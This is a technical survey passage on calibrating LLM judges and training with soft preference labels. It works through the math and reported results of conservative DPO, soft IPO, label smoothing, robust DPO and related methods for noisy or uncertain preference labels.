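GRPO and DPO both lowered ECE, and only DPO lowered AUROC, so the table supports a weaker claim than the paper's summary that both methods degraded the model's confidence. Xie and colleagues explain the lower ECE by higher accuracy, since a model that nearly always reports high confidence looks better calibrated when it is right more often. Their starting model had already gone through reinforcement learning, so the experiment is better evidence that supervised training repairs calibration than that GRPO and DPO damage it. The tasks were also classification and question answering, not comparing answers.

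*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) provides cleaner evidence that reinforcement learning harms calibration, because its experiment started from a model with no prior reinforcement learning, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B. Training used questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs, and gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. On six datasets outside the training task, accuracy hardly changed, but ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

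### Rewarding the right probability

In the same study, a different reward fixed much of the problem. The model wrote an answer and a confidence q, and received

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer was correct and 0 if not. The second term is the Brier score. If an answer has a probability s of being correct, the best confidence to state is q = s, and the average reward is then s². The model gains by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and by giving its true probability. On HotpotQA, ECE was 0.03 with this reward and 0.37 with the ordinary one, at nearly the same accuracy (62.1% against 63.0%). On the six other datasets it was 0.21. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the same combination of correctness and Brier score, and also draws on the confidence that the model expresses during its reasoning.

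Log loss doesn't work as a replacement here because it has no upper limit. An answer with a 50% chance of being correct would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would score 0. A judge that chooses between two answers doesn't have this problem, since the log-loss term is the same for both verdicts when the confidence is accurate.

Some judges express their confidence through the probabilities of their verdict tokens instead of writing a number. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes a reward for such models, in which a sampled option receives 1 minus its probability if it is right and 0 minus its probability if it is wrong. On average, the update follows half the gradient of the Brier score. But when the labels are known, minimizing a proper scoring rule directly has the same optimum and avoids the noise of sampling.

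In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a judge to estimate the share of a population that would prefer an answer. They compared two ways to allocate 50,000 annotations. For supervised fine-tuning, they collected ten votes on each of 5,000 prompts and trained the judge to output the average. For reinforcement learning, they collected one vote on each of 50,000 prompts and gave the judge a reward of 1 − (p − y)², where p is the judge's estimate and y is the vote, coded as 1 or 0. One vote per prompt is enough because the average reward is highest when p equals the true share. If the true share is 0.70, an estimate of 0.70 receives an average reward of 0.79, while an estimate of 0.99 receives about 0.71.

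They compared the trained judges with the untrained judge's verdict tokens, with and without temperature scaling. The last column below gives the average difference between an answer's probability when it comes first and when it comes second. For the leaning pair in the previous section, with probabilities of 0.88 and 0.52, this difference would be 0.36.

| Judge | Method | Agreement with majority | ECE | Same verdict in both orders | Difference between orders |
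|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Verdict tokens | 80.7% | 0.129 | 79.6% | 0.191 |
| | Temperature scaling | 80.7% | 0.083 | 79.6% | 0.124 |
| | Supervised | 83.1% | 0.097 | 83.8% | 0.188 |
| | Reinforcement learning | 87.1% | 0.088 | 89.3% | 0.103 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Verdict tokens | 73.8% | 0.210 | 65.3% | 0.339 |
| | Temperature scaling | 74.0% | 0.153 | 64.9% | 0.195 |
| | Supervised | 82.6% | 0.134 | 82.8% | 0.183 |
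| | Reinforcement learning | 85.8% | 0.102 | 90.1% | 0.096 |

Reinforcement learning gave the highest agreement and the least position bias for both judges. Its advantage in calibration is less clear. According to the paper's text, fine-tuning beat the other methods on every measure, but temperature scaling had the lowest ECE for Gemma and used a tiny fraction of the compute. However, temperature scaling couldn't make the judge pick the right answer more often.

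Comparing the two methods doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, because reinforcement learning also had ten times as many prompts. Li and colleagues attribute its lead to the variety of prompts. The practical lesson for anyone with a fixed annotation budget is still to label more pairs once each instead of fewer pairs many times.

A larger reservation is that the votes came from Gemini-2.5-Flash playing randomly chosen personas, not from people. The ECE figures therefore show how well a small judge matches the spread of a larger model's votes. The only test against human judgments used about 1,000 pairs from PandaLM, each labeled by three people. The Gemma judge trained by reinforcement learning agreed with the majority on 73.2% of them, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4. This test didn't measure calibration, so it is still unknown whether 70% of human readers would prefer a response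 when the judge's confidence in it is 0.70.

### Learning which verdicts to trust

If a judge's confidence hardly separates correct verdicts from incorrect ones, rescaling can't help. Mistral-7B's verdict probabilities had an AUROC of only 0.53 (0.5 is chance) on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data. In that case, one can train a second, much smaller model to estimate when the judge is right.

In *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) asked the judge about each pair many times, each time with a different selection of labeled examples in the prompt. The examples imitated five annotators with five labeled pairs each. The researchers then trained a small neural network to turn the resulting probabilities into one confidence value. They compared verdicts that people agreed with to verdicts that people disagreed with, and penalized the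 network unless it scored the former higher by a certain margin. Training also adjusted the margin, since a wider one separates the verdicts better but is harder to achieve on noisy data.

With about 3,000 training examples per dataset, AUROC rose to 0.68 for Mistral-7B on the Helpful and Harmless data, and from 0.60 to 0.70 for Llama3-70B on AlpacaEval, a set of instructions with competing answers. The network ranked verdicts better than the judge's own probabilities did for every judge and dataset in the main comparison.

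The training rewards only the correct order, so the output is not a probability. A network that gave 0.3 to every good verdict and 0.2 to every bad one would have a perfect AUROC. Before using the output as p, one would still have to fit it to labeled pairs, for example with a logistic regression. The method also requires many judge calls. Five annotators with five examples each allow 155 different selections, and the method as described runs the judge on all of them for every pair, or 15.5 million calls for a dataset of 100,000 pairs.

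## Soft labels as targets: conservative DPO and label smoothing

Conservative DPO, the loss that uses p as the training target, was originally designed to handle errors in hard labels. In a 2023 note, Eric Mitchell assumed that labels are flipped at a fixed rate ε and set the training target to 1 − ε instead of 1.

The loss follows from treating each pair as a classification problem with two classes, "answer 1 is better" and "answer 2 is better". The policy gives them probabilities σ(h) and 1 − σ(h), which equals σ(−h). The usual classification loss, cross-entropy, takes minus the log of each class's predicted probability, multiplies it by the class's target probability and adds the two results. Targets of 1 and 0 leave −log σ(h), which is DPO. Targets of p and 1 − p give

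−p · log σ(h) − (1 − p) · log σ(−h)

In Mitchell's version, p is 1 − ε for every pair. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* uses the same formula with a separate p for each pair.

As h grows, the first term falls at the rate p · (1 − σ(h)) and the second rises at the rate (1 − p) · σ(h). The net push on h is the difference, p − σ(h). It is positive while the policy's confidence σ(h) is below the judge's confidence p, zero when the two are equal, and negative when σ(h) is above p. Training on a pair therefore stops moving h when h equals the log-odds of p.

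| Pair | p | Push at h = 0 | Push at h = 3 | h where the push is zero | Loss at that h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.95 | 0.45 | −0.003 | 2.94 | 0.20 |
| Leaning | 0.70 | 0.20 | −0.25 | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| Near-tie | 0.52 | 0.02 | −0.43 | 0.08 | 0.69 |

Dividing the stopping point by β gives the log-ratio gap, which is how much log-probability answer 1 has to gain relative to answer 2. At β = 0.1 the gaps are 29.4, 8.5 and 0.8, and doubling β would halve them.

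With soft labels, the loss no longer goes to zero. For the near-tie, it falls only from 0.6931 to 0.6923, because most of the loss comes from the uncertainty in the label itself. A nearly flat loss curve on a dataset full of near-ties therefore isn't a sign that training has failed, and loss values from soft-label and hard-label runs aren't comparable.

### What the target leaves open

Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C-3DPO*, write the stopping condition in terms of the two answers' probabilities:

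π(y₁) / π(y₂) = (p / (1 − p))^(1/β) · π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)

At β = 0.1 the exponent is 10, so odds of 19 to 1 on Canberra become a factor of 6 trillion. But the equation fixes only the ratio of the policy's two probabilities, so many pairs satisfy it. In an example adapted from theirs, β is 1, p is 10/11, and the reference model gives the two answers probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01, so the policy's ratio has to reach 20. Probabilities of 0.4 and 0.02 satisfy this, but so do 0.004 and 0.0002, which leave the preferred answer four-fifths less likely than under the reference model.

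A soft target therefore stops the margin from growing forever, but it doesn't stop the preferred answer from becoming less likely. Asadi and colleagues add a penalty to DPO that keeps the sum of the two answers' log-probabilities near its starting value, so that one has to rise when the other falls. Using hard labels and models of up to 13 billion parameters, they report better scores than DPO alone on MT-Bench, a test of conversation.

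The penalty would conflict with a soft target on short answers. If the reference model already gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.5, its log-probability can rise by at most 0.69, so nearly all of the 29.4 gap has to come from making "Sydney" less likely.

### Soft labels as an average over hard ones

Suppose we draw a hard label at random each time a pair comes up in training, and answer 1 wins with probability p. The DPO loss is −log σ(h) when answer 1 wins and −log σ(−h) when answer 2 wins. Its expected value is exactly the conservative DPO loss. This holds at every value of h, so the expected gradients are also the same.

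The difference is in the noise. A sampled label gives a push of either 1 − σ(h) or −σ(h). These differ by 1, so the standard deviation of the push is √(p(1 − p)). For the leaning pair this is 0.46, against an average push of 0.20 at the start of training. For the two emails it is 0.50, against an average push of 0.02, and it would take more than 600 draws to bring the random error down to the size of the push. A soft label gives 0.02 every time. (Noise from which pairs end up in a batch is still there.)

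This equivalence doesn't apply to thresholded labels, which always give a push of 1 − σ(h). That push is too large by 1 − p (0.05, 0.30 and 0.48 for the three pairs). Soft labels make training smoother when they replace sampled labels, but change what the policy learns when they replace thresholded ones.

### One constant or a value for each pair

Label smoothing in DPO usually applies a single ε to the whole dataset. With ε = 0.1, every pair has a target of 0.9, and its loss is lowest at h = 2.2. That margin is somewhat low for the Canberra and Sydney pair and 27 times too high for the two emails. A constant ε limits overfitting but doesn't distinguish doubtful pairs from clear ones.

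A constant target can also be inconsistent with itself. Suppose a dataset ranks three answers to one prompt, A over B over C, and includes all three pairs. Margins add up under Bradley-Terry, so if the target margin is 2.2 for A over B and for B over C, the margin for A over C should be 4.4. But the constant target sets it to 2.2 as well. The best compromise is about 1.6 for the two adjacent pairs and 3.3 for A over C. Targets computed from reward-model scores avoid this problem because score differences also add up, but the margins implied by a prompted judge's separate verdicts might not.

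Another way to treat pairs differently is to give each its own beta, as *SP^2DPO* (2026) does with a language model's help. With hard labels, this changes how fast the loss falls as the log-ratio gap grows, but the loss still has no minimum at a finite gap.

The common training libraries offer only a constant smoothing value. In PyTorch's *Source code for torchtune.rlhf.loss.dpo*, the loss is Mitchell's, with one `label_smoothing` value that defaults to zero. TRL is a widely used library from Hugging Face. An older version of its DPO manual page, *DPO Trainer*, had a section on conservative DPO, which users turned on by setting `label_smoothing` between 0 and 0.5. The newer version lists the setting only for two other losses, EXO and robust DPO. Robust DPO corrects for reversed labels instead of aiming at a softer target. Anyone who reuses an old configuration should check that the setting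 still has an effect with the default loss.

TRL's data format has fields for the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer, but none for p. Hugging Face's *Training customization* explains how to work around this by overriding the loss in a trainer subclass and supplying a custom function that adds p to each batch. The new loss is binary cross-entropy with h as the input and p as the target, which takes about one line of code.

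One can also leave the software unchanged and repeat the data. If the leaning pair appears ten times, seven times with answer 1 as the winner and three times with answer 2, plain DPO has the same average loss on it as conservative DPO with p = 0.70. But every pair needs the same number of copies, so training takes ten times as much compute.

Reproducing p accurately doesn't guarantee better answers. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization* reports that conservative DPO produces weaker text than a loss that uses p as a weight.

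### How much to smooth when there is no p

Many datasets contain only hard labels, with no record of confidence. For these datasets, Huang, Sharma and Mao (2024) argue in *Enhancing Language Model Alignment* that the amount of smoothing should differ from pair to pair. They call their method Confidence Aware Label Smoothing (CALS).

Let q be the true probability that answer 1 is preferred. The ideal push is q − σ(h), but training sees only one label, drawn at random. Smoothing by an amount α turns that label into a target of 1 − α if answer 1 won and α if it lost. With α = 0, the push is right on average but differs by a full unit depending on the draw. With α = 0.5, both labels give the same push, so there is no variance, but the label no longer matters. The best α in between minimizes the average squared error of the push:

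q · (1 − α − q)² + (1 − q) · (α − q)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives α = 2q − 2q². If the criterion is instead how often the gradient is exactly right, the best choice is α = min(q, 1 − q), because the likelier label then gets the correct target.

| q | min(q, 1 − q) | Target for the likelier label | 2q − 2q² | Target for the likelier label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.095 | 0.905 |
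| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.499 | 0.501 |

For the leaning pair, α = 0.42 cuts the average squared error from 0.21 to 0.034 but introduces bias. The average target falls from 0.70 to 0.53, so the average push at the start of training falls from 0.20 to 0.03.

That is a poor trade in a realistic batch, because averaging over many pairs reduces variance but not bias. If 32 pairs like the leaning one all push the policy's parameters in the same direction, the same criterion gives a best α of only 0.07. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their result is hard to extend to larger batches. If a calibrated judge supplies p, using p as the target gives the ideal push with no bias or variance, so there is no trade-off.

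CALS can't use q directly because each prompt appears only once or a few times in the data. It estimates reliability from the policy's own predictions during training:

1. Sort the pairs into bins by how far σ(h) is from 0.5, so that a pair where the policy is 65% sure of either answer lands in the same bin.
2. In each bin, count how often the policy has favored the recorded loser.
3. Use that fraction as α for new pairs in the bin, blended with a starting value α₀ that counts as a chosen number of earlier pairs.

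To take an invented example, suppose α₀ is 0.10 and carries the weight of 100 pairs. The bin for 60% to 70% confidence has received 400 pairs, and the policy favored the recorded loser in 140 of them. Then α = (0.10 · 100 + 140) / (100 + 400) = 0.30, and the recorded winner's target is 0.70. The update needs no extra passes through the model because DPO already computes σ(h).

Huang and colleagues also calculated that if labels for a pair split according to q, with q above 0.5, the policy settles at a probability of 1 − 2q + 2q². For the leaning pair that is 0.58 (h = 0.32), well below 0.70 (h = 0.85), because the method counts disagreement twice. The 30% of labels that favor answer 2 already lower h, and smoothing then weakens all the labels. Huang and colleagues regard the extra caution as an advantage.

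With a judge's thresholded labels, CALS could make the opposite error and smooth too little, because it measures how predictable the labels are rather than how confident the judge was. If the judge always favors the longer email, even slightly, the policy can learn to predict the labels. Disagreements then become rare and α shrinks, which reduces the smoothing where it is needed.

Huang and colleagues first tested the two formulas on synthetic classification problems where q was known. Smoothing by min(q, 1 − q) had the lowest average test loss, and smoothing by 2q − 2q² had the lower variance. They then trained Zephyr-7B and Starchat2-15B on data from UltraFeedback and Orca, and compared CALS with DPO using constant smoothing α₀. For both models, GPT-4 and the reward model ArmoRM each preferred the CALS answers more often. The Zephyr-7B result also held at three smoothing values, and α₀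 had little effect on CALS's performance.

The paper shows the win rates only in bar charts, so the size of the gain is hard to judge. One of the two evaluators was also close to the training data, because its ArmoRM score predicts UltraFeedback's overall rating. The experiments give some evidence that varying the smoothing works better than keeping it constant. They didn't include a run with a judge's own p as the target, the comparison that would matter most to someone who has a judge.

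### A squared loss with soft targets

Identity preference optimization (IPO) replaces DPO's logarithmic loss with a squared one, (g − 1/(2β))², where g = h/β is the log-ratio gap. For every pair, this loss is minimized at g = 1/(2β), which is h = 0.5. Asadi and colleagues point out that this amounts to giving every pair the same soft label, σ(0.5), or about 0.62.

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization* gives the version with a separate p for each pair, which it calls conservative IPO and which one can also call soft IPO:

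(g − (2p − 1)/(2β))²

As with conservative DPO, this loss equals the average loss over sampled hard labels, apart from a constant. The sampled loss is (g − 1/(2β))² with probability p. With probability 1 − p the answers swap places and it is (g + 1/(2β))². Expanding the average gives a square centered on (2p − 1)/(2β), plus that constant.

In terms of h, the target is p − 0.5. The paper writes the loss with h in place of g, although its h already includes beta. Implementing the formula as written would make the margins ten times too large at β = 0.1.

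| Pair | p | Stopping h, conservative DPO | Stopping h, soft IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.45 |
| Leaning | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Near-tie | 0.52 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

At the start of training, the gradient on each pair is proportional to p − 0.5 under both conservative DPO and soft IPO, so both losses give the three pairs the same relative weight. Their targets differ, however. For doubtful pairs, the soft IPO target is about a quarter of the conservative DPO target, which is the log-odds of p, and dividing soft IPO's beta by four would remove the difference. For confident pairs, no single beta makes the targets match. If the judge's p for the clear pair rises from 0.95 to 0.999, the conservative DPO target rises from 2.94 to 6.91, while the soft IPO target rises only from 0.45 to 0.499.

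Soft IPO is therefore much less sensitive to a judge that is overconfident near 1, such as one that reasons before its verdict, but it treats clear and certain pairs almost the same. It is also more sensitive to outliers, because the push from its squared loss grows with the distance from the target, while the push in conservative DPO never exceeds 1. A few pairs with extreme values of g can therefore dominate a batch.

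### When the policy labels its own data

A policy trained with DPO assigns a preference probability, σ(h), to any pair of answers, so it can serve as its own judge. In *Spread Preference Annotation*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) used this to extend a small set of labels. They started from a fine-tuned Mistral-7B and ran DPO on 2,000 labeled pairs, 3.3% of UltraFeedback. Then they ran three rounds on 8,000, 20,000 and 30,000 new prompts. In each round the policy wrote two answers per prompt, and they used σ(h), computed against the original model, to label one as preferred.

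The method discards most of this confidence by turning σ(h) into a hard label, but restores some of it during training by smoothing labels. After the first 20% of training steps, the 10% of pairs on which the policy's confidence in the recorded winner is lowest get a target of 0.9 instead of 1. Because the policy used to find doubtful labels descends from the one that produced them, the researchers also tried a slightly different detector. They extrapolated from the reference model through the current policy to approximate a model that had moved further in the same direction, then used its confidence to pick the pairs.

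The win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 is how often the trained model's answers beat GPT-4's across 805 instructions. The length-controlled win rate adjusts for the evaluator's preference for long answers.

| Version | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on the 2,000 labeled pairs | 7.68% | 9.03% |
| Self-labeling, no smoothing | 19.91% | 14.41% |
| With smoothing of doubtful pairs | 19.94% | 14.70% |
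| With the extrapolated detector | 21.13% | 15.39% |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from the self-labeled data. Smoothing unsurprisingly adds little. It applies to only a tenth of the pairs, and for a pair with σ(h) near 0.5, changing the target from 1 to 0.9 reduces the gradient by about a fifth. The extrapolated detector seems to do more, but its gain is still small compared with other sources of variation. When the full method was run for two rounds with three different samples of 2,000 labels, the length-controlled win rate ranged from 13.77% to 16.38%.

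Replacing the hard labels with the policy's full p wouldn't necessarily help here. If the next round keeps the original model as the reference, the policy that produced the labels already has σ(h) = p on every pair, so the gradient, which is proportional to p − σ(h), is zero and the policy doesn't change. *Spread Preference Annotation* uses the latest policy as the new reference, which resets h to zero, so soft targets would produce some change, but only by adding the same margins a second time. Self-labeling improves the policy by making it more confident in its own judgments, and a target that matches its current confidence removes the pressure to change. A soft target is more useful when p comes from a judge with information the policy lacks.

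## Correcting for labels that are reversed

A soft target makes the policy less confident, but it doesn't correct for wrong labels. Other losses are designed to do so by estimating what the loss would have been with correct labels.

Wrong labels do limited harm until they are common. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) trained a small model with DPO on summaries and dialogues. They used a larger reward model to define the correct labels, reversed a chosen share of them, and measured how often the trained model's answers beat the starting model's. Below a flip rate of 30%, raising the rate by 10 percentage points lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 45%, but at 50%, where the labels carry no information, it made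 the model worse.

Gao and colleagues cite estimates that 20% to 40% of commonly used preference pairs are mislabeled. These estimates treat any disagreement with a reference label as an error, so they probably include differences of taste as well as actual mistakes.

Raising beta didn't reduce the damage. Dropping the pairs with the smallest reward gaps did, but only when errors fell mostly on close pairs. In that case, keeping only pairs with a confidence above 0.8 improved the results even though it discarded more than half the data. The confidence came from the reward model that defined the correct labels, so it was more reliable than any real judge's confidence would be. When every pair was equally likely to have a reversed label, filtering left the proportion of reversed labels unchanged and didn't help.

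### Robust DPO

Robust DPO is designed for flips of this second kind. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that every label has the same known probability ε, below 0.5, of being the reverse of the true preference. Their loss takes the DPO loss for the recorded label, subtracts part of the loss for the opposite label, and rescales the result:

[(1 − ε) · (−log σ(h)) − ε · (−log σ(−h))] / (1 − 2ε)

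To see why this works, let A be the DPO loss that a pair would have with its correct label, and B the loss with the label reversed. With probability 1 − ε, the recorded label is correct and the robust loss is [(1 − ε)A − εB] / (1 − 2ε). With probability ε, the label is reversed, A and B trade places, and the loss is [(1 − ε)B − εA] / (1 − 2ε). In the average of the two cases, the B terms cancel:

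[(1 − ε)²A − ε²A] / (1 − 2ε) = A

The last step holds because (1 − ε)² − ε² = 1 − 2ε. The loss is therefore unbiased, meaning that its average over random flips equals the loss on correct labels. For example, take ε = 0.3 and a policy that favors the better answer by a margin of 1, so that A = 0.31 and B = 1.31. The robust loss is −0.44 if the label is correct and 2.06 if it is reversed. Its average is 0.7 · (−0.44) + 0.3 · 2.06 = 0.31, which equals A.

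Robust DPO's push on h is (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε) − σ(h), which has the same form as conservative DPO's, but with a target above 1. At ε = 0.1, conservative DPO lowers the target from 1 to 0.9, while robust DPO raises it to 1.125. This push is stronger than ordinary DPO's by ε/(1 − 2ε) on every pair, including those with reversed labels. The correction works because correct labels outnumber reversed ones.

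The correction makes training noisier. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the bound on the policy's error grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε), where ε is the fraction of labels that are reversed. Reaching a given quality therefore takes roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as much data as with correct labels, which is 1.6 times at ε = 0.1, 6.25 times at 0.3, 25 times at 0.4 and 100 times at 0.45. The steep rise near 0.5 fits the drops in performance that Gao and colleagues measured, although they trained with ordinary DPO. The proof covers simplified policies, comparable to a language model in which only the last layer is trained, and it assumes that the starting model's answers are varied enough.

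In their main test, Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to continue IMDb movie reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. They kept only pairs with a clear difference in reward, which left 10,000 for training, and reversed 40% of the labels at random.

| Training | Mean reward after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| DPO, correct labels | 0.99 |
| Robust DPO | 0.99 |
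| DPO | 0.88 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.83 |
| IPO | 0.82 |

Conservative DPO probably did worse than ordinary DPO because it counts the flips twice, as CALS does. The reversed labels already lower ordinary DPO's target for the better answer to 0.60, and smoothing by 0.4 would lower it further to 0.52, close to the 0.50 that means no preference.

This test met robust DPO's assumptions exactly, since the flips were random and the researchers knew the rate. The other methods' scores are also noisy. Ordinary DPO scored 0.93 after 200 steps and 0.72 after 400, then rose to 0.88.

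Nobody knows the true flip rate for Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues, so the researchers tried four values and chose 0.1. They measured how much each method improved the model's win rate against the dataset's preferred answers, relative to the starting model. With Llama-2-7B, the improvement was 51.2% for robust DPO, 45.8% for DPO and 39.2% for conservative DPO. With GPT-2-large, it was 24.3%, 22.2% and 18.3%, respectively. The researchers gave conservative DPO the smoothing value that had worked best for robust DPO, which may not have been the best choice for conservative DPO.

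Ordinary data rarely has a fixed, known flip rate, but data with label privacy does, because the system protects annotators by reversing each label at random with a published probability before anyone sees it. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) reports that robust DPO beats DPO on such labels. Robust DPO also beat DPO when the researchers added flips at a rate of about 27% to data that needed no privacy, a gain they compare to the benefit of label smoothing. Robust DPO performed better when someone corrupted the labels before the random flips than after them. This is probably because its correction amplifies corruption after the flips by the full factor of 1/(1 − 2ε), where ε is the flip rate, which is 2.2 at this rate.

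### When the assumed rate is wrong

*ROPO* (2024) points out that robust DPO's guarantee holds only if the assumed rate equals the true one. To see what happens otherwise, suppose that a pair has many labels, that a share s of them favor answer 1, and that we assume a flip rate e. Averaging the push over the labels gives

(s − e)/(1 − 2e) − σ(h)

so the policy moves toward a probability of (s − e)/(1 − 2e). For the leaning pair with s = 0.70, the results are:

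| Assumed rate e | Effective target | h where training stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary DPO) | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 0.10 | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| 0.20 | 0.83 | 1.61 |
| 0.25 | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| 0.30 | 1.00 | never |
| 0.40 | 1.50 | never |

If answer 1 is simply right and the true rate of reversed labels is 0.30, assuming a rate of e = 0.10 leaves the policy with a soft target of 0.75. Underestimating the rate is a mild error that leaves some smoothing in place. Overestimating it is worse. At e = 0.40, the average push never falls below 0.5, and the loss goes to minus infinity as the margin h grows. Ordinary DPO also has no stopping point when all the labels for a pair agree, but its push fades as the margin widens.

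If readers actually split 90 to 10 and 25% of labels are reversed, the right setting is e = 0.25. Slightly overestimating e then only makes the policy overconfident, and the loss stays bounded below until e exceeds 0.30. But we can't determine from the labels alone which of these cases we are in.

With one label per pair, the robust loss can be unbounded below even when the assumed rate is correct, because it approaches −εh/(1 − 2ε) as h grows on a single pair. The proof relies on cancellation across labels, which protects the policy only if similar pairs share parameters and their errors offset each other. A policy that can memorize each pair separately would keep lowering the loss by fitting every label, including the wrong ones. A small assumed rate and a short training run are therefore safer than the proof alone would suggest.

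### Using the judge's doubt as the flip rate

A judge that gives a probability for every pair seems to supply a flip rate for every pair too, ε = 1 − p. At the start of training, where σ(h) = 0.5, the robust push becomes 1/(2(2p − 1)):

| Pair | p | Conservative DPO | DPO | Robust DPO with ε = 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Leaning | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
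| Near-tie | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 12.5 |

The pair of nearly identical emails now counts 22 times as much as the pair comparing Canberra with Sydney, and a pair at exactly 0.5 would have infinite weight.

This follows from treating doubt as label error. Suppose 1,000 pairs each have a right answer, and 48% of their labels are reversed at random. Then 520 labels push the model the right way and 480 push it the wrong way, a surplus of 40. At the start of training, 1,000 correct labels would give a total push of 500. To match that, each of the 40 surplus labels has to supply 12.5. The formula assumes that every near-tie has an answer as clearly right as the one in the Canberra example, and that label error is the only source of doubt.

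Even the cancellation fails with a judge's labels, because they come from a threshold, not random draws. If the judge gives the longer email 0.52 in all 1,000 pairs, every label favors the longer email and the total push is 12,500, which is 25 times what correct labels would give.

Robust DPO needs the probability that a label is reversed, given the true preference, whereas a calibrated judge gives the probability p that answer 1 is better, given what it read. Under the judge's probabilities, the expected DPO loss on the correct label is the conservative DPO loss with p as the target. So if the judge's p is all we know about a pair, we should use it as the target, even when the only doubt is whether the judge made a mistake.

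A correction can still do better if the judge errs at random across many similar pairs, because the policy can then learn the rule that most of the labels follow. One might measure the judge's error rate on mathematics problems with known answers and use that single rate for all the mathematics pairs, so that no pair gets an extreme weight.

### Estimating which labels are wrong

Three recent methods estimate a separate flip probability for each pair or annotator from the training data, without using a judge's p. Two of them rest on the same loss. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, call their version flipping-aware DPO. It maximizes the probability of the recorded label, which can arise from a true preference for answer 1 or from a reversed preference for answer 2:

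−log[(1 − ε) · σ(h) + ε · (1 − σ(h))]

Chowdhury and colleagues considered this loss too, but rejected it because its average over flips differs from the DPO loss on correct labels. Xu and colleagues prove that it nevertheless has the same best policy as DPO on correct labels, provided the flip rates are accurate. The push on h is DPO's push, 1 − σ(h), multiplied by

(1 − 2ε)σ(h) / [(1 − 2ε)σ(h) + ε]

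Here is how the four losses push on a pair with ε = 0.30:

| Loss | Policy rejects the label (h = −3) | Start (h = 0) | Policy accepts the label (h = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.65 | 0.20 | −0.25 |
| Robust DPO | 1.70 | 1.25 | 0.80 |
| Flipping-aware DPO | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.03 |

When the policy assigns a 95% probability to a label being wrong, the first three losses push hardest toward that label, while the flipping-aware loss gives it almost no weight. At the start of training, the flipping-aware loss has a push of 0.5 − ε. With ε = 1 − p, the three example pairs would start with the same pushes as under conservative DPO. If the estimated ε is above 0.5, the push changes sign and the policy learns the opposite preference.

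Xu and colleagues estimate ε with a logistic regression on six features of the pair: the average and the difference of the two answers' lengths, log-probabilities and implicit rewards. After a warm-up for the regression, training alternates between updating the regression and updating the policy.

They tested the method by reversing labels in two datasets. With 40% of labels reversed in HH Golden, Pythia-1B trained with the method ranked 98.8% of clean test pairs correctly, against 58.6% with DPO and 56.8% with robust DPO. With 40% reversed in UltraFeedback, Llama-3.1-8B beat its starting model 68.5% of the time when trained with the method and 56.1% when trained with DPO.

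These results come from conditions that favored the method. The researchers reversed a label whenever a logistic model built on the same kinds of features gave a probability above 0.8, so the errors followed a pattern that the method could learn from length alone. When no extra labels were reversed, Pythia-1B's win rate on UltraFeedback was 66.9% with the method and 67.0% with DPO, so there is little sign that the method finds errors already in the data. It also can't distinguish reversed labels from real disagreement. If readers of technical answers disagree more about long ones, the regression could treat their disagreement as error.

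#### RE-PO

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimate reliability for each annotator instead. Let η be the probability that an annotator's label is correct. The method alternates two steps, a procedure known as expectation-maximization:

1. For each pair, compute the probability w that the recorded label is correct, using both η and the policy's own preference: w = ησ(h) / [ησ(h) + (1 − η)(1 − σ(h))].
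2. Update the policy with conservative DPO's loss, using w as the target, and move η toward the average w of that annotator's labels.

In the first step, the log-odds of w equal h plus the log-odds of η. At η = 0.9, the target starts at 0.90. When h reaches 0.85, the policy's preference is 0.70 and the target has risen to 0.95. The target's log-odds always stay 2.2 above the policy's, so the policy never reaches this soft target and training never stops.

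When η is above 0.5, a very low w weakens the update toward the recorded label but doesn't reverse it, although Cao and colleagues write that it does. The formula makes w larger than σ(h), so the push w − σ(h) still favors the recorded label. This push is identical to the flipping-aware push with ε = 1 − η. In one of their examples, the prompt asks for a single category number, and the preferred answer gives the number but then invents further problems. The method assigns that label a w of 0.037. At η = 0.9, the remaining push would be about 0.03, so training would nearly ignore the label, and only other pairs could teach the policy the opposite preference.

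The main experiments used data without annotator names, so a single η covered every label. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Training | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 28.5% | 40.8% |
| DPO with label smoothing | 29.7% | 41.3% |
| Robust DPO | 28.1% | 37.3% |
| DPO with RE-PO | 35.5% | 44.1% |

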